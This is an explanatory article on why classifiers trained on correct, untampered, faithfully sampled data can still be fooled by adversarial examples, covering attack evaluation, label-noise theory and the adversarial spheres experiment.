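# Why models trained on flawless data can still be fooled by adversarial examples

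## What is an adversarial example, and what would flawless training data be?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a trained model answer wrongly. In the usual illustration, an image classifier recognises a panda in a photograph, but after an attacker shifts the colour values a little, it names something else. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that the two pictures can be so alike that a person sees no difference between them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) already put the number of papers on the subject at more than 3,000.

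Adversarial examples can fool models that do their ordinary work well, which is puzzling. This can happen even when the training data has no wrong labels, no interference by outsiders, and no shortage of examples. Those faults are the first things to suspect, and some of them do real harm. Explaining how models can be fooled without them requires defining some terms.

### Average error and worst-case error

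A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Ordinary image files store each value in steps of 1/255. Researchers also often use MNIST, which holds 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, which holds larger photographs of many kinds of object.

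The examples come from a data distribution D, which determines how often each pair of an input x and its correct label y occurs. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce a loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low score. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly.

Without a limit on changes to the image, an attacker could fool a classifier by replacing the panda with a bus. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the change δ that the attacker may add to x, under a chosen measure of size. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by up to eight steps each. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of about 2.3/255 in every value,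 or half the full range in one value alone. Croce and colleagues use these two budgets for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet.

With a budget fixed, the two kinds of error are:

$$\text{average error}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)\neq y\big)\qquad\quad \text{worst-case error}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{for some}\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\big)$$

Standard accuracy is one minus the first quantity and robust accuracy is one minus the second. Training works with the loss in place of a count of errors, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the same contrast in that form:

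$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;L(\theta,x,y)\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

On the right-hand side, the attacker picks the most damaging change δ for each picture, but the pictures still come from D, and the result is an average over them. Since δ = 0 is always within the budget, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy.

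Robust accuracy can be far lower than accuracy on unaltered images. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.0% within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An older copy of the RobustBench tables also lists 0.00% for the same network within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

These figures are meaningful only if the correct label stays the same for every change within the budget, so researchers choose a small ε. Mądry and colleagues point out that an earlier evaluation allowed changes of 0.7 per pixel, although any limit above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, which no classifier could label. Norms are also a crude measure of what people notice. A slight rotation can be a large change in the ℓ2 norm even when people can't see it. Croce and colleagues therefore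 call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

### What an attack can prove

Finding the most damaging δ is a search problem, and the usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around x and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient gives, for every one of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. In the ℓ∞ version each value moves by a fixed amount α in that direction. If the result has left the budget, the attacker brings it back to the nearest permitted point (the projection, written Π), and then repeats the whole step:

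$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a typical configuration: 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget long, with three random starting points per image. It counted only the worst of the three results.

Some evidence supports the method. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that PGD might miss isolated points with higher loss.

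A successful attack proves that a model can be fooled on a given image, because anyone can run the model on the altered version. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists within the budget, or that the search missed it. Tests count both cases as robust, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that one MNIST network had an accuracy of 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one start, but 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts. An exact calculation would remove the doubt, but Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays feasible as the network grows.

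Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the standard loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its answers, so a model can look robust only because its scores were scaled up.

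Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed series of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that scaling does not affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so vanishing gradients do not hinder it. Croce and Hein ran the series on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack is still a common benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it and lists the same four attacks.

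AutoAttack's figure remains an upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench lists the best known figure beside it, and the two sometimes differ considerably. One defence falls from 18.50% to 7.40% when attacks already in AutoAttack are run with more restarts. Another falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when the adversarial examples come from the simpler model its designers built it on. A third scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would rank it first in the table, but 73.10% against an attack adapted to its design, which ranks it second.

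A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the answer for a given image. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. For one network on the leaderboard, proofs cover 32.24% of the test images and 32.64% are still classified correctly under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies between the two. But that network gets only 44.73% of unaltered images right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative, and for most networks the gap between the bounds is wide. An attack can therefore usually show conclusively that a model is vulnerable, but evidence that it is robust is usually provisional.

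### The ways in which data can be flawless

Flawless data may mean data in which every label is correct, a standard that real datasets seldom meet. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined the test sets of ten common benchmarks, using an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and people to check them, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average. Researchers call wrong labels label noise, whatever their cause. To be certain that every label is correct, researchers generally have to construct the data from a known rule, and much of the theoretical work uses data made this way.

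Flawless data may mean data that is free of tampering. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a training set, and people outside the field easily confuse it with adversarial examples. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) explains that a poisoner changes only the training data, so that training yields a damaged model, while someone who makes an adversarial example changes only the test input. According to an OECD summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also separates the two, calling them poisoning and evasion.

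Poisoning is a serious problem. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the training set. A guarantee against tampering would stop that attack, but it wouldn't by itself prevent adversarial examples, which an attacker can create without changing the training set.

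Flawless data must also be sampled faithfully, meaning that the training examples come from the same distribution, D, as the inputs on which the model will be tested. A collection of road signs photographed only in daylight can have perfect labels and no tampering and still be a poor guide to signs at night. An attacker picks altered images for the harm they do, and D may almost never produce such images. If so, a perfectly faithful sample will contain practically none of them, and they will have practically no effect on average error. It is therefore logically possible for a model to have low average error and high worst-case error, though this alone does not explain why training should produce that combination.

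A training set of 50,000 pictures can be correct, representative and free of tampering, and still leave much of the distribution D unseen. Theorists therefore sometimes assume the learner has unlimited data, or knows D fully, to find out whether adversarial examples arise only from a shortage of data.

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of existing text, a task in which "correct label" has no clear meaning. A document can be accurate, untampered and typical of the internet and still contain material the developer would rather the model had never seen, such as instructions for building a weapon. Removing such text before training is called data filtering. The corresponding attack on a language model is a hostile prompt, which is text written to make the model do what its developers trained it not to do.

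Unless otherwise specified, flawless data means data with correct labels, no tampering and faithful sampling. Unlimited quantity and filtered text are additional conditions that must be stated explicitly in any argument that depends on them.

### How the phenomenon came to light

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether a network that classifies a picture correctly will also correctly classify every picture very close to it, as most people in computer vision assumed. For a given picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the network assign l to x + r while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l.

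The search succeeded on every network for every picture they tried. They altered various photographs that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, had classified correctly, so that it labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an image file.

The direction of a change to an image affected the network's accuracy far more than the size of the change. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, left MNIST digits barely readable to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to 0%.

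The other result concerns transfer, which is when an adversarial example made against one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two separate halves of 30,000 images and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made against a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network trained on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. This effect was weak, but when the researchers enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. The vulnerability therefore could not be just a quirk of one network or of the particular images it had memorised.

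The authors guessed at the cause, suggesting that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which a random draw never hits even though they lie arbitrarily close to every point. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, later made the analogy exact with a rule that sorts real numbers into positive and negative but reverses its answer for rationals. The rule is right with probability one on randomly drawn numbers, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. This shows that a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still be vulnerable at every input. But Tanay and Griffin object that the example doesn't explain why a neural network would learn such a strange rule.

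### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a much simpler cause. A very simple classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products, and chooses between two classes by whether the sum is positive or negative. Suppose the input is a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker changes each value by 8/255, or about 0.031.

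One such change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.031, roughly 0.0003. That is nothing. But the attacker can choose the sign of each change to match the sign of its weight, so that all 3,072 contributions push the same way:

$$3{,}072\times 0.01\times \tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.96$$

Now suppose the signs are random. The contributions mostly cancel, their expected sum is zero, and the typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of values:

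$$\sqrt{3{,}072}\times 0.01\times \tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.017$$

The aligned change moves the score about 55 times as far as the random one, even though it changes no pixel by a larger amount. If an image has a score of 0.5, the aligned change reverses the classification, while a random change would do so only with a fluctuation of nearly 29 standard deviations. In general, for n values with weights of average size m, the aligned change moves the score by ε × m × n.

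Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them largely from linear or nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a linear attack should therefore work on them too. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, which amounts to one big step of PGD. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, which leaves the digits legible, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In a control experiment, networks trained with random noise of up to the same size on every pixel still misclassified at least 86.2% of the digits altered by the attack, about what one would expect if random changes rarely point in the harmful direction.

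Tanay and Griffin accepted that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity is enough to explain them. Their main objection was that increasing the number of dimensions does not increase the effect of the aligned change relative to the score. Both grow in proportion to the number of values, provided that weights and pixels keep the same typical sizes. They checked this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make 99% of the digits come out wrong, the attacker needed an ℓ2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both amount to about 0.16 per pixel, so the roughly fiftyfold increase in dimensions had not made the classifier easier to fool.

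They also built a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. If each of the 5,000 pixels in the right half has a weight of 0.01, as in the example above, a black image scores 0, a white one scores 50, and the boundary lies at 25. An aligned change of 8/255 moves the score by about 1.6. To cross the boundary, the attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would no longer call that image black either.

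So a change of 0.96 can fool the model only if an image's score is within 0.96 of the boundary, and the linear argument doesn't explain why ordinary images would be that close. The premise that deep networks behave linearly around an input is also doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many separate linear pieces of the network. This refutes strict linearity but is compatible with the success of the fast gradient sign method, which only requires the pieces to slope in roughly the same direction. The comparison between aligned and random changes also still holds, and it explains well why noise is harmless.

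Tanay and Griffin's own proposal, boundary tilting, starts from the observation that real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put heavy weight on a direction in which real images barely differ while losing almost no accuracy, because that direction almost never affects its answer for a real image. Its boundary then tilts until it lies close to the data, and an attacker can cross it with a small change along that direction. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the amount of tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. A strong penalty pushed the classifier towards simply comparing each input with the average image of each class, and fooling it then took large, visible changes. With a very weak penalty, the classifier fitted the training data more closely, and much smaller changes could fool it.

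## How much do wrong labels contribute?

The linear classifiers that Tanay and Griffin trained became easier to fool as they fitted their training data more closely. Close fitting is especially risky when some labels are wrong. A model interpolates its training data when it gives every training example the label that came with it, including any wrong ones. Statisticians traditionally took this as a sign of a bad model, and *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes a textbook's warning that such a model "will typically generalize poorly". Yet large neural networks can fit many wrong labels and still classify new images well. Researchers call this benign overfitting because average error stays low, but it can greatly increase worst-case error.

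### Small wrong regions everywhere

Suppose nearly all inputs in some region belong to class 0, but one training example there is mislabelled as 1. An interpolating classifier must output 1 at that point, and usually does so in some neighbourhood of it too. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) analyses a method that makes this neighbourhood very small. The method divides the input space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, and their equivalents in higher dimensions) with training examples at the corners, then averages the corner labels, giving nearer corners more weight. If one corner has a wrong label, the classifier errs on 1/2^d of the simplex in d dimensions. That is a quarter of a triangle, but less than a thousandth of a simplex in ten dimensions, so a randomly drawn input almost never falls there.

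Their main result on adversarial examples covers a whole family of such methods. Let f* be the classifier that gives every input its more probable label, and let Aₙ be the set of inputs on which a classifier trained on n examples disagrees with f*. As n grows, two things happen together:

$$\Pr(x\in A_n)\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{every input lies within } 2\epsilon \text{ of } A_n,\ \text{for any fixed } \epsilon>0$$

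The probability that the second statement holds approaches 1 as n grows. The proof uses a finite number of balls of radius ε that together cover the input space. Each ball has some chance of receiving a training example, and each example has some chance of a wrong label. With enough data, every ball therefore almost certainly contains a mislabelled example, and every input shares a ball with one. Belkin compares the result to raisin bread, where every crumb is near a raisin even though the raisins take up a negligible part of the loaf.

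This picture resembles the earlier analogy with the rational numbers, but it also explains why a model would learn such a strange rule. The model fits every label in its training data, including the wrong ones.

The theorem assumes that the input space is compact (closed and bounded), that every part of it has a non-zero probability density, and that labels have some chance of being wrong at every input. It also assumes that the classifier interpolates and that it is consistent, meaning that its answers approach those of f* as data accumulates. Consistency makes the total probability of the wrong regions approach zero, while interpolation and label noise spread these regions through the input space.

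The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, supplied a figure. Let η be the share of wrong labels and N the number of balls, with a radius of half the attacker's budget, needed to cover the inputs. Any interpolating classifier then has an adversarial error of at least 1/4, with probability 1 − δ, once the number of examples reaches

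$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

In high dimensions N is enormous. For MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, they estimated that m would have to be about 10⁷⁸⁴, although experiments show the effect with 50,000 images. No proof could close this gap for all distributions and classifiers, because Paleka and Sanyal constructed a high-dimensional case in which a classifier fits exponentially many noisy examples and remains robust on almost all inputs. So with a realistic amount of data, wrong labels do serious harm only when combined with something else, such as tightly clustered inputs or a model that fits the labels in a damaging way.

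### Clusters and representations

Wrong labels can make a classifier vulnerable with far less data when the inputs are clustered. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania et al., 2020) considers a distribution in which a modest number of balls of radius ρ hold much of the probability, and each ball contains only one class. Once every ball has a mislabelled training example, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can move any input in a ball onto a mislabelled example, where an interpolating classifier, which fits every training label, gives the wrong answer. If 100 separate balls share the whole distribution equally and 1% of labels are wrong, the paper's formula shows that about 92,000 training examples are enough for 99% confidence that such a classifier is vulnerable on every input. But Paleka and Sanyal doubt that real image datasets have clusters like these.

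Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on data designed to fit it. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They then flipped a share of the labels, trained a four-layer network and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD. When the pixel noise was weak, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its test error and adversarial error were both low. With stronger pixel noise, it fitted all the labels, and adversarial error rose with the share of wrong ones. At one setting, test error stayed very close to zero across a range of wrong-label rates while adversarial error jumped. The same pattern appeared on the full MNIST dataset.

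Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation of the images, as the theory predicts. After 20 iterations, the network classified the correctly labelled examples well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 iterations.

Whether a model can fit wrong labels depends on how it represents the inputs, as Sanyal and colleagues showed with a problem about classifying numbers. The inputs cluster around whole numbers, and the correct label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain binary digits of the nearest whole number is odd or even. One learner considers only rules of this form, which give all inputs near the same whole number the same label, so it cannot fit an isolated wrong label among them. With enough data, the rule with the fewest training errors is exactly right,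 and changing an input by less than 1/4 never makes it misclassify that input.

Another learner describes a class as a collection of intervals on the number line. By placing a tiny interval around each mislabelled example, it can fit every training label and still have zero error on new inputs. But for any budget, however small, enough noisy data leaves such a classifier with an adversarial error of at least 10%. Both learners train on the same data, but only the one able to fit the noise becomes vulnerable.

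### Black and white images

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows how fragile a standard image network can become on an almost trivial task. Each image is CIFAR-10-sized and either all white (every value is +1) or all black (every value is −1). Random noise then shifts each value by up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly and withstand any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.9, because every value is at least 0.9 away from zero and a smaller change can't flip its sign.

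Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, on 10,000 of these images until it reached 99.9% training accuracy. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one epoch, or one pass through the data, the network was robust. During training, the network learned the correct boundary first, then became fragile as it fit the roughly 1,000 wrong labels. Fitting them requires the network's output to change very steeply between nearly identical images.

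According to Nakkiran, the effect needs both label noise and pixel noise. Without pixel noise, all white images would be identical, and the network could not fit the wrong labels because a classifier must give identical images the same answer.

Wrong labels alone don't explain a figure as low as 0.01. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 in each value. If a network has learned to label even one white image "black", an attacker can turn any other white image into that one by changing each value by at most 0.2, whatever the training method. The actual figure was twenty times smaller, so the region the network assigned to the wrong answer must extend well beyond the mislabelled images, and that is a result of how the network learns.

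### A case in which correct labels are enough

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression, in which the weighted sum that a linear classifier computes serves as a numerical prediction. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of α can shift the prediction by up to α times the length of the weight vector, written ‖θ̂‖. Averaged over the training data, the two kinds of error therefore satisfy

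$$\text{adversarial error}\ \ge\ \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2+\text{ordinary error}$$

Hao and Zhang studied a model with many more weights than it needs, where training selects the shortest weight vector that fits every example exactly. They proved that, under the conditions for benign overfitting and with enough label noise, ordinary error falls to zero as data accumulates while adversarial error grows without limit. The true rule is robust, so the vulnerability comes from fitting the noise. They also found that under further conditions, ridge regression, which penalizes long weight vectors, cannot make both errors small at any penalty strength.

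If the labels contain no noise, the fitted weight vector is a projection of the true one, so it can't be longer and the model stays robust. Correcting every label would solve the problem in this setting, but not for every model. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) reports that interpolation can do harm even with perfect labels, although Hao and Zhang call the effect in that paper's setting mild.

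### How many labels are wrong in real datasets

The average of 3.3% given earlier for ten benchmarks conceals large differences. In the image datasets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* found these shares of wrong labels:

| Dataset | Share of labels found wrong |
|---|---|
| MNIST (test set) | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (test set) | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 | 1.54% |
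| ImageNet (validation set) | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (test set) | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | 10.12% |

The search may have missed some errors, so the true shares may be higher. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set and judged about 12% of the labels incorrect. They also found that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class and 3.8% show none from any ImageNet class, so many images have no single correct label.

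Most of these figures describe test or validation images, whereas a model interpolates its training labels. Volkov and colleagues explicitly make no claim about ImageNet's training set. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not estimate how many. If CIFAR-10's training labels are as accurate as its test labels, about 270 of the 50,000 are wrong.

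The 270 wrong labels seem unlikely to reduce a network's robust accuracy to the 0.0% reported earlier by themselves. Two photographs that differ by no more than 8/255 in each of their 3,072 values look like copies of each other, so few test images can be that close to a mislabelled one. To have such a large effect, the wrong labels would have to change the network's answers on images far from the mislabelled ones. Nakkiran's experiment shows that this can happen when all the images are nearly alike, but photographs vary much more.

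Transfer is also hard to explain by label noise alone. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two halves of MNIST, which contain different mislabelled images and probably very few of them, yet some adversarial examples transferred between the networks.

### What cleaning labels could fix

There appears to be no published experiment that corrects the training labels of a standard image dataset and measures the change in robust accuracy. The closest test introduced errors instead. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 exactly, either with its original labels or with labels chosen by a majority vote of three human annotators. About 9% of the annotators' labels were wrong, but the two models were almost equally robust. Random errors at the same rate reduced robustness noticeably more.

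Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual images. Few ordinary images resemble these, so if a model learns the wrong label for the region around one, few test images are at risk, whereas random errors also fall among typical images. To support this, they showed that the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images were harder than average for a network to classify unless it had seen them in training. If adding human errors to 9% of the labels barely matters, correcting the last half a percent of labels probably won't help much either. This inference is indirect, because the original labels were not perfect and the experiment covers only one kind of human error.

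*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) removed low-quality images, many of them ambiguous to people, before adversarial training. This method trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Robustness stayed the same or improved, but standard accuracy fell, which suggests that many of the removed images were useful. Removing difficult images is also not the same as correcting labels.

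Adversarial training also resists some label noise without any cleaning. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training labels, an ordinary network fitted every one. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of them randomised, but it still fitted about 8,000 of the 9,000 randomised labels. Adversarial training can also add label noise. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that giving an altered image the label of the original is sometimes a mistake, which cleaning the original dataset would not prevent.

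Correcting test labels makes the measurement more accurate but doesn't change the model. This correction can matter a good deal in other kinds of robustness research. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared models' accuracy on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult unaltered images, with the accuracy their ImageNet scores would predict. Correcting the labels moved the average for 22 models from 3.7 points below the prediction to 2.1 points above it. For adversarial robustness, however, correcting 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels can't change robust accuracy by more than 0.54 points.

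Cleaning the training labels should help most when errors are frequent and fall among typical examples, and the model is flexible enough to fit them. Stopping training early can prevent some of the same harm. Neither measure addresses fragility from other sources. In a reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that noise and overfitting can produce adversarial examples, but argued that fixing these faults would still leave the adversarial examples that arise from predictive but fragile patterns in the data.

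Sanyal and colleagues likewise concluded that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, and found that correct labels can be too coarse. They trained one network on the detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its answers into broader categories. At every perturbation size they tested, this network was more robust than one trained on the same images with the broader categories from the start. Networks are also vulnerable in the two-spheres experiment, where a mathematical rule guarantees that every label is correct, so wrong labels are not a necessary cause.

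## Can a model that learned only from correct examples, and almost never errs, be fooled?

Such a model can be fooled, as Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Spheres* with a dataset that is flawless by construction. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, given as a list of 500 numbers. Every point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, an inner one of radius 1 and an outer one of radius 1.3, and the model has to tell which.

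To generate a point on the inner sphere, a computer draws 500 numbers from a normal distribution and divides each by the length (the ℓ2 norm) of the vector they form. Multiplying the result by 1.3 gives a point on the outer sphere. Researchers can generate as many points as they like, and every label is correct because a point's length determines its label. Nobody has tampered with the data, and the training and test points come from the same distribution. With photographs, researchers have to assume that a small change doesn't alter the correct label, but here they can check any altered point by measuring its length.

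The classes do not overlap either. The rule "inner if the length is below 1.15, otherwise outer" classifies every point correctly, and no change shorter than 0.15 can move a point across that boundary.

### Errors that random testing missed

Gilmer and colleagues first trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They trained the network for a million steps and used 50 new points at each step, for a total of 50 million, so it could not overfit a fixed training set.

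The researchers then tested the network on 10 million random points from each sphere, and it classified all 20 million correctly. This result makes an error rate above 1.5 in 10 million unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. A network that errs on one point in 10 million would still have about a 14% chance of making no errors on this test.

To look for errors deliberately, the researchers used a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after each step. This keeps the point on the sphere, so its correct label stays the same however far it moves. One variant of the search stopped at the first error, and another continued until it could no longer increase the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

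The attack found errors close to ordinary points, with the nearest error an average of 0.18 away from a random starting point. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and even the nearest pair among 10,000 random points is about 1.25 apart. Random points on spheres in 500 dimensions are so far apart that even 50 million training points cover the spheres only sparsely. About 25 million of them were on the inner sphere, but the one nearest to a new test point there would typically be more than 1.2 away.

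The attack on the sphere finds errors within the data distribution. This is evidence against a hypothesis common at the time, that adversarial examples generally lie outside the distribution, where a model has had no examples to learn from. Every point on the sphere is equally likely to be sampled, so each error is as likely to turn up as any point the network classifies correctly. Random testing misses the errors because together they occupy a tiny share of the sphere.

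The network was also fragile between the spheres. From a point on the inner sphere, the nearest point that the network labelled "outer" was on average only 0.08 away, roughly half the 0.15 that the best boundary would allow. That nearest point was about 1.07 from the centre.

Gilmer and colleagues plotted the network's answers on flat slices through the space. On a slice in random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle. When one direction came from the attack, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently classified some points more than 2 units from the centre as belonging to the inner sphere. On a slice spanned by two such directions, it misclassified the entire circle where the slice cuts the outer sphere. A circle makes up so little of a 500-dimensional sphere that random points practically never land near it.

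This result required high-dimensional data. When trained on only 100 points of two-dimensional data, the same kind of network made no visible errors on either circle. Below about 60 dimensions, the researchers could train the network so that their attack found no errors.

### A network with visible errors

An attack can miss errors, so the researchers also studied a network whose weights show directly whether it has any. This quadratic network has one hidden layer, in which each unit squares its input, and it adds up the results. After a suitable rotation of the input x into new coordinates z, its score is

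$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2-1$$

and it answers "outer" when the score is positive. The coefficients αᵢ depend only on the network's weights.

Rotation does not change a point's length, so the squares zᵢ² add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.3² = 1.69 on the outer one. If every coefficient lies between 1/1.69 (about 0.592) and 1, the weighted sum can't exceed 1 on the inner sphere or fall below 1 on the outer one, so the network makes no errors. A single coefficient above 1 causes errors on the inner sphere, and one below 1/1.69 causes errors on the outer sphere. These errors first appear where the sphere meets that coefficient's axis. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which must fit between the two spheres for the network to be perfect.

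When the quadratic network had 1,000 hidden units and trained on an unlimited supply of new points, all 500 of its coefficients ended up in the permitted range, which proves that it had no adversarial examples on the spheres. When the researchers instead trained it repeatedly on a fixed set of one million points, it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. An early version of the paper reports 394 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹¹. The text of a later revision gives 325 and 10⁻²⁰, although a figure caption there keeps the earlier numbers.

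A made-up example shows how this is possible. Suppose half of the 500 coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so that all of them are outside the permitted range. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so its weighted sum is about 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The errors in the two groups cancel, leaving the sum well below 1, and the network correctly classifies the point as "inner".

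Gilmer and colleagues estimated error rates by treating the weighted sum as normally distributed, which for the inner sphere gives

$$\Pr(\text{error})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i(1-\alpha_i)}{\sqrt{2\sum_i(1-\alpha_i)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. In the example, the fraction is about 7.1 and the estimated error rate is less than one in a trillion. An attacker, however, can shift squared length into the coordinates with the large coefficients. The network errs once they hold three-quarters of the total, and a typical point needs to move only 0.26 to get there. The researchers caution that the normal approximation may be inaccurate for such rare events, but it matched the measured error rate wherever errors were common enough to count.

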